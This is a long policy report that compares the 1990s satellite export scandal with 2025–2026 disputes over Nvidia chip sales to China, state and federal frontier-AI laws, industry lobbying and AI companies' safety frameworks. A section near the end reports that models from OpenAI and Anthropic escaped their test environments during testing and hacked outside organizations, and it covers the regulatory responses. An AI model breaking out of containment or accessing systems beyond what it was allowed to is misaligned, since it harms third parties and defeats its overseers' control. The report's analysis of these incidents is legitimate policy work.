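Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, also objected in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is limited by how many chips it can manufacture, not by how many it can sell. If Huawei already sells everything it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China does not give Huawei more customers this year. Selling Nvidia's chips there would add to China's total computing power.

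McGuire's objection is convincing for the next few years but less so over a decade. Chinese engineers who have to use Huawei's chips will improve the software for them, and a guaranteed market makes it easier for Huawei and its suppliers to invest. The size of these effects depends on when China's factories can make advanced chips in large numbers, which is the main fact the two sides dispute.

### What the sales and the controls did

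Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire estimated that Huawei's 2025 output had about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and he expected that share to fall to about 2 percent by 2027. These estimates suggest that the controls, particularly those on chipmaking equipment, had kept China well behind.

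The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million chip components for Huawei, which had used other companies to conceal its role. Some of Huawei's apparent progress therefore came from evading the controls and is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

The clearest evidence that the permitted chips mattered comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose low-cost models surprised American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 rule. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or less than two months. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links between H800s well enough to produce one of the best models of the time.

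DeepSeek's success supports both sides to some extent. Nvidia's critics can point out that a better-drafted rule would have kept the H800 out of China. Opponents of controls can answer that the restriction on link speed led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips, which suggests that he would rather have had those chips.

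Smuggling makes both arguments harder to test. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their total processing score would match that of about 940,000 H20s. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected Nvidia to sell China slightly more than a million H20s that year. Smugglers may therefore have supplied nearly as much processing power as Nvidia's legal H20 sales, but the smuggling estimate is too uncertain to be sure.

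Prosecutors have confirmed large-scale smuggling. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Weeks earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over a scheme that sent about 400 A100s to China.

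In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he said the diversion happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

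Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent computing power to others, possibly including firms linked to the Chinese military. Huang answered that "they're not my customers" and that identifying the final users was a real problem. His answer was accurate, but it also showed the limits of relying on exporters to know their buyers, since a license can bind the company that buys a chip without identifying who uses it a year later.

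### Technical support for DeepSeek

On January 28, 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to his letter, Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently, and Nvidia staff had noted internally that DeepSeek's V3 model needed fewer chip-hours than American developers typically used for comparable models. The documents covered work in 2024. American officials have since accused DeepSeek of helping China's military.

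Moolenaar acknowledged that nobody outside the government had reason at the time to connect DeepSeek with the Chinese military, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer entitled to normal support. Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for that military to depend on American technology.

Nvidia's reply did not address the efficiency gains, the letter's main subject. It also fits poorly with the argument that sales keep China dependent, since Nvidia assured Congress that the most sensitive Chinese customer would never become dependent. Still, chip companies routinely help customers tune their software, and the letter did not show how much of V3's efficiency came from Nvidia's engineers and how much from DeepSeek's own engineers, who published many of their methods.

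Moolenaar used the episode to press for strict enforcement of the new H200 rule, which bars the chips from going to military users. He argued that if Nvidia had not known that DeepSeek might have military uses for its chips, the company's assurances about its customers were not enough of a safeguard. The Commerce Department's chip limits had focused on hardware, but a chip within the limits becomes more valuable when its designer helps the buyer use it.

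### How the bills entered the defense act

Congress began to act on the H200 before any scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. In July, Senator Banks got it into the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Two other measures went in with it, and Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

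Nvidia and AMD responded by lobbying the White House, and by late September they were pushing it to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table with China. She, Schumer and Kim held a news conference on September 23 as Trump met Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). In late October White House officials gave congressional staff their comments on the measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

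The companies had reason to expect success, since the same approach had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Then, on November 12, Huang resigned after reports that he had had an affair with a former executive of a Singapore chip buyer. Some American officials suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, though the FBI reportedly considers this unproven. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, after Trump had publicly pushed for his return. Trump said he had "made the deal."

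The scandal quickly affected policy. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was growing on limits to chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026), and Moolenaar called for including export controls in the year-end defense bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*, 2026). The senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*).

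Criticism continued after Huang's reinstatement. He answered House members' questions in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and two days later he was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on export controls. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and an official there told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

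Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, approved adding the three bills to the defense act. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the bills needed, according to Faisal. Scott had not publicly supported the measures before. He opened the hearing by saying of chip shipments to China, "that door must be slammed shut."

The scandal probably weakened opposition to the bills, which had already been in the Senate's defense bill for four months. Nvidia's most effective advocate was answering questions about his own conduct, and a lawmaker who sided with the company in private negotiations risked having to explain it in public. The bills might have passed without the scandal, because support for them had been growing since January.

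### What the provisions would do

The main terms, as Faisal describes them, are:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
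| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules |

The administration already does not allow Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly prevent the president, for 18 months, from changing his mind as he did over the H20 in 2025. H200 sales could still be licensed case by case, subject to the new 30-day review. If Chinese buyers keep avoiding the H200, Congress may have few of those licenses to examine.

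Negotiators had already softened one part of the package. An earlier draft would have banned ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and similar firms from servicing restricted equipment in China. The revised version would instead require them to get American permission. The change matters a good deal to ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

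Nvidia has also moved toward one of the bills. On November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for tracking processors, which could support government audits. Huang told senators that it could help verify where chips are, but conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. A legal tracking requirement would at least apply to Nvidia's competitors too.

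By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the three bills but had not released the final text of the defense act, and neither chamber had voted on it. Details such as the exact chip threshold and any presidential waiver could still change.

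## How AI developers influence the security rules that bind them

Chip makers argue with the US government over which customers they may supply. The rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly cover how those companies run their own laboratories, and the developers wrote the first versions of many of these rules.

### What security costs a developer

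A developer's most valuable property is its model weights, and their size makes them easier to guard. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If outgoing traffic is limited to 10 megabits a second, copying the model takes more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. At a gigabit a second, it takes a little over two hours. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted limits of this kind and began requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Such measures slow the company's own researchers, who copy and modify models constantly.

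Developers also have to contain models while they test them. To find out what an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) can do, they have to give it tools and often network access. Sealing the test environment completely makes the test less realistic, and building a convincing imitation of the internet takes engineers' time.

Once a model is on sale, the developer has to stop customers from using it to design a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. Developers often have smaller models screen the questions and answers. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that one version of these filters added about 24 percent to the computing power needed to run its model and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. Reporting an incident takes less work, but customers and competitors learn what went wrong, and a short deadline forces the company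 to report before it has finished investigating.

These costs put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals don't bear them. Companies have used this to justify weaker promises of their own and to argue for laws that bind everyone.

### From company frameworks to California's law

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company chose which dangerous capabilities its framework covers, how it will test for them, and the thresholds at which it promises stronger safeguards.

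In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have replaced some of this discretion with legal duties. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to protect weights from theft, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year from 2026, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

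In July 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It objected to a proposed state agency for frontier models and to letting the attorney general penalize a company before its model had caused any harm. Legislators removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks, although Congress had passed no law addressing them. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and might give the public a false sense of security.

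Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and in July he rebuilt it around a report from experts whom Newsom had appointed. The new bill required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, but it did not bar the release of dangerous models. The July text also required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement before the final vote in September. Technology companies had opposed compulsory audits in other bills as too burdensome, so their influence is the most likely explanation, though this is unproven.

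That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law grants much less, letting a state office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, arguing that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programs. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

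The law leaves most of a framework's contents to the developer. The developer must explain how it protects its weights and assesses catastrophic risks, but it sets its own thresholds and can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. A developer must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a model without triggering a report.

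### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, the votes were 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Like SB 1047, the bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it.

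Several industry groups opposed New York's RAISE Act. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress said the bill would be ineffective and stifle innovation, and they called on Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, backed another opponent, the American Innovators Network.

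New York's procedure gave AI developers a second chance to influence legislation after the legislature had voted. A governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and meanwhile negotiate "chapter amendments," changes that legislators agree to pass later. The San Francisco Public Press reported that technology lobbyists exploited this process, whose details the public does not see.

In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE wording, so her version went further than at least one industry group wanted. Having the same rules in both states would suit national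 companies, but the negotiations were private and it is unclear which company, if any, suggested it.

The legislators then won back part of what Hochul had removed:

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
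| What the company must write | Safety protocols | A framework like California's | A framework describing its general approach |

Industry also got a narrower definition of what companies must report, which New York Law Journal (2025) described as making only the more egregious acts reportable. Hochul pressed for the lower fines. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* notes that industry groups pushing for the changes had held fundraisers for her. The timing looks bad, but Hochul gave up the 15-day deadline that the industry wanted, and nobody has shown that the fundraisers caused any of the changes.

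New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original frontier AI bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. City & State New York (2025) called her first proposal a complete rewrite and credited legislative leaders with strengthening it. She signed the amended law on March 27, 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that it closely tracked California's law in many respects. The amendments also moved the effective date from March 2026 to January 1, 2027.

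Technology companies were meanwhile asking Washington to stop states from regulating AI. In late 2025 their allies tried and failed to put a moratorium on state AI rules into the annual defense act, the same law Congress had used for satellites in 1998. Dayen, a critic of Hochul's changes, argued that the industry was combining federal pressure with state lobbying. If a governor weakened a state law, the industry would not need the federal government to preempt it.

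### Lobbyists and election money

Frontier developers started with small lobbying budgets and increased them quickly. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

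| Organization | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, federal lobbying | Over $3 million | About $3.5 million by the end of June |
| OpenAI, federal lobbying | About $3 million | About $2.2 million by the end of June |
| Meta, federal lobbying | About $26 million | The largest technology spender in the first quarter |
| Leading the Future, a political committee | More than $100 million in pledges at its launch | $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 |
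| Public First, a rival committee | Launched late in the year | At least $20 million from Anthropic to its affiliated nonprofit |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The older technology companies have far larger lobbying operations. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, including 88 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 86 for Meta. The Alphabet and Meta counts overstate those companies' lobbying on security rules because they cover many subjects besides AI.

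Election spending was larger and more visible. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) traced the main super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in OpenAI funded Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Public First, which favored tighter regulation, was then formed to counter it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave an associated nonprofit millions more on the condition that the money not go to elections. Meta planned to put tens of millions into state races through its own committees.

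The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. He lost in June to Micah Lasher. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future then held back on spending. By late October it had $34 million in cash, and only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

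Spending in the general election did not help the industry much. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans the committees supported lost. Public First called the result a blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, although its own money comes partly from an AI company's chief executive. The spending against Bores may still have had an effect that election results don't show, since a state legislator considering whether to sponsor the next bill now knows that doing so might draw similar spending.

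The Campaign Legal Center reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave such groups more than $180 million before the midterms. The center, which campaigns for limits on political money, treats these donors as one industry pursuing favorable rules. But its total includes donors who were paying to defeat each other's positions on regulation.

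### When a company's own promise became expensive

A company can abandon a strict safety framework when keeping it would mean giving something up. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if the danger from its models grew faster than it could build safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also said it would publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

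OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, revising its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because safeguards at one company would do little good if dangerous models were available elsewhere.

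In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its stricter standard for securing model weights, shortly before first applying it to a model. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Employees who already have access to the systems are among the hardest thieves to stop, and stopping them would have required some of the controls that most disrupt research.

The three companies are partly right about rivals, because a pause by Anthropic would not stop OpenAI. But when every developer makes its caution depend on the others', no company has to act first, and they can all weaken their safeguards without breaking a promise. California's law allows a company to revise its framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

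### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic's risk reports were supposed to let outsiders judge the company's safety for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on AI systems that speed up AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also pointed out that the report relied heavily on tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published.

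In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

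METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

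METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help competing developers move faster.

The reason for the redactions is commercial, but it also concerns security, because a technique that speeds up AI research would help a rival in China as much as one in California. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusion, which was less comfortable for the company than Anthropic's own August report, and METR could state openly that material had been redacted. Even so, legislators who want to write a rule about this risk have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR could do the work only because Anthropic gave it access. A company that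 refused such access would have attracted less criticism for redacting.

### The models that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. By September Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering other companies' systems, and Meta had reported a testing incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems.

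These were failures of containment, and the public learned about them mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. California's law probably did not require the companies to report them, because its definition of a loss of control covers only incidents that kill or injure someone.

The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

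- controls on what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including a commitment to ensure that they do not hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord created no legal duties, though its text says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

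On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates. By December 31 each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards in place and aim to have its board committee meet. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is a party to these commitments. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

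The companies can hire auditors quickly, but auditors need a standard to check against, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. A year after California's legislators deleted compulsory audits from SB 53, the companies are promising audits, with no fine for missing the deadline. The promises still have some value because the accord covers all six companies, so none can use a rival's absence as an excuse, and because the public deadline gives journalists and members of Congress something to ask about in January.

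The European Commission has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can investigate developers of the most advanced models and fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about the escapes, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor their models.

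Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly to open that month or in January. The Commission said it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies' best defense may be that the act exempts research, since both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that defense holds, the law does not cover a model during testing, when its developer knows least about what it will do.

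### Developers who ask for stricter rules

AI companies don't always lobby for looser rules, and some have asked governments for more restrictions. Anthropic is the clearest case. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay arguing for strong controls on AI chips. That April the company urged the Commerce Department to keep, and partly tighten, a Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, that would have capped chip exports to most countries. Nvidia mocked Anthropic's claims about smuggling as "tall tales." When the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

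Chip controls also help Anthropic's business by keeping Chinese competitors short of computing power and leaving more chips for American buyers. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, which all buy chips in very large quantities, reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act and its priority for American buyers.

Decisions that cost Anthropic money are better evidence of principle. In September 2025 it stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei's remark about North Korea came about two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so he was criticizing the main commercial interest of one of the company's investors.

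OpenAI would gain about as much as Anthropic from cutting off Chinese rivals' supply of chips, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that his instinct was that export controls don't work. Advantage over rivals therefore can't by itself explain why the two companies differ on export controls. OpenAI also has a competing interest, since it was planning large data centers in the Persian Gulf, which need American chips and permission to export them.

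Altman's views on domestic regulation have also changed. In May 2023 he told senators that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Licensing was a distant prospect when he proposed it, and by 2025 OpenAI had far more products to release and more competitors trying to release theirs first.

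Critics think that Anthropic's support for safety laws is also strategic. In October 2025, Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. SB 53 is weak evidence for that charge, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It better supports the milder charge that Anthropic backed a law that bound large rivals that had promised less, but required few changes from Anthropic, which already published a framework.

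A developer that sincerely feared its own technology would want a law that bound everyone, so that it could be careful without falling behind, but a developer that wanted to slow its rivals might ask for the same law. Amodei's calls for the whole industry to slow down, made after Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone, are consistent with both motives. Anthropic's response to rules that would have constrained it more than its competitors is more useful evidence. It asked legislators to limit the penalties SB 1047 would impose before harm occurred, narrowed its own standard on insiders, and withdrew the promise to pause alone. Anthropic has given up revenue for its principles, but it has been much less willing to give up its competitive position.

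## Where the comparison between satellites and AI holds and where it fails

Satellite makers, chip makers and frontier AI developers have all pressed for changes to American security rules, but they sell different products and want different things from China.

| | Satellites in the 1990s | AI chips | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs guarding | Engineers' advice about rockets, more than the satellite | The chip, and advice on using it | Weights that a thief can copy, and dangerous capabilities |
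| What companies want from China | Cheap launches, and later sales | Sales | Little; Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers |
| Who holds the evidence | Companies, licensing offices and some monitors | Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies | The developer |
| Foreign substitutes | European satellites, nearly as good | Chinese chips, well behind | Chinese models such as DeepSeek's |
| How visible the harm is | Public explosions, but gains to missiles that nobody could trace | Some documented smuggling, but hidden final users | Some disclosed break-ins, but thefts that may go unnoticed |
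| Divisions within the industry | Few in public | Chip makers against some of their largest customers | Rival political committees |
| What moved Congress | News of a waiver, a criminal investigation and a donor | The H200 decision, then the Nvidia scandal | Nothing yet; Congress has passed no binding law |

### Evidence, substitutes and scandal

With both satellites and chips, officials depended on companies for the facts and were slow to act on them. The Commerce Department kept Hughes's Apstar-2 documents for almost three years before the Defense Department saw them. It also moved slowly on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June.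 The government did not blacklist Megaspeed until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

Nvidia says the government never sent it an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not share its concerns with Nvidia. Jensen Huang said he knew little himself, and according to the committee's Republicans, he could not tell them how many chips Megaspeed had bought or what checks Nvidia had made. *'Willful blindness'* (Schifrin, 2026) reports that Huang repeatedly denied any role in vetting. Loral had likewise said that its chairman took no part in the failure review, but its faxes to Beijing recorded what the engineers had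 sent. Chips, by contrast, change hands several times, so no single company's files show where they ended up.

The availability of foreign substitutes is the industry's weakest argument in the chip case. Hughes could name a German company that had taken its orders, but David Feith estimates in a 2026 Hudson Institute paper that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also says Huawei's newest chip still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A buyer can connect more of the weaker chips, using more electricity and engineering, so the gap between single chips overstates the gap in what China can build. The gap is still much wider than the one between American and European satellites in the 1990s.

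The 1998 and 2026 scandals both raised questions about the government and the companies involved. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December 3 hearing that the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). But Congress had started work on the chip bills months before the 2026 scandal, while in 1998 it acted only after the scandal.

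### Engineers who help a customer succeed

The closest parallel between satellites and AI chips is the help that engineers give after a sale as part of their ordinary job. Hughes could not launch its next satellite until China's rocket worked, so its engineers had a reason to improve the rocket. Nvidia's engineers have a similar reason to help a customer train its model, because a customer who succeeds with Nvidia's chips is likely to buy more of them.

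This help can matter more than the product. A chip's performance is fixed when it leaves the factory, and the Commerce Department can set a limit on it. Better methods let the customer get more out of every chip it owns, including smuggled ones. They also stay with the customer's engineers when the chips wear out or the government stops further sales.

American officials recognized this problem long before the satellite affair. The Bucy Report, a 1976 study that shaped the Defense Department's controls, defined technology as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product, rather than the product itself. The department then drew up a list of critical know-how, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's study of Cold War export controls. Even James Lewis, a strong critic of export controls, concedes in his CEPA essay that controls on military jet engine parts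 have succeeded because they covered the know-how needed to make them.

Advice from an American engineer is probably worth more to a Chinese company today than it was to a Soviet factory, because Chinese companies are better able to use it. Lind and Mastanduno describe a Soviet chemical plant whose managers made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns counterclockwise. They use the example to show how little Soviet industry learned from the equipment it imported. They contrast it with Chinese companies, which absorbed foreign technology in solar panels and batteries and went on to lead those industries.

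The parallel is limited because Hughes and Loral advised China on a Chinese rocket, which they did not sell, while Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek use Nvidia's own chips. A rule against the kind of help Loral gave would have affected few other transactions, but a rule against the kind Nvidia gave would cover much of its normal customer service.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted such service for chip factories, barring Americans from supporting the development, production or use of chips at certain Chinese plants. *Chips, China and Choke Points* (Steinfeld, 2025) reports that American equipment suppliers stopped installing machines and withdrew their staff within days. The rule took effect quickly because the help came from identifiable people working at known sites. Engineers who help with AI training can do most of their work remotely, so a similar rule would be harder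 to enforce.

### A launch service and a product that stays

The most important difference between the cases is that satellite makers went to China mainly to buy launches, while chip makers go there to sell chips. This difference determines whether safeguards can make the trade reasonably safe.

The American satellites that China launched for Australian and Hong Kong customers arrived in guarded crates and then went into orbit, so the danger to American security came mostly from the advice that the exporters' engineers gave. If monitors could have stopped that advice, China would have earned money and practice from the launches but learned little else. With AI chips, the danger is the computing power that the customer is buying. An exporter delivers all of it even without giving any advice, and the chips keep working for years.

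Lewis says the launches also gave the United States an intelligence advantage, because China let dozens of American experts inspect its rockets and monitor launches. A chip sale brings no such access by itself. The laboratory test that H200s must pass before export shows only what the chips can do, and the final user may be a company that Nvidia has never dealt with.

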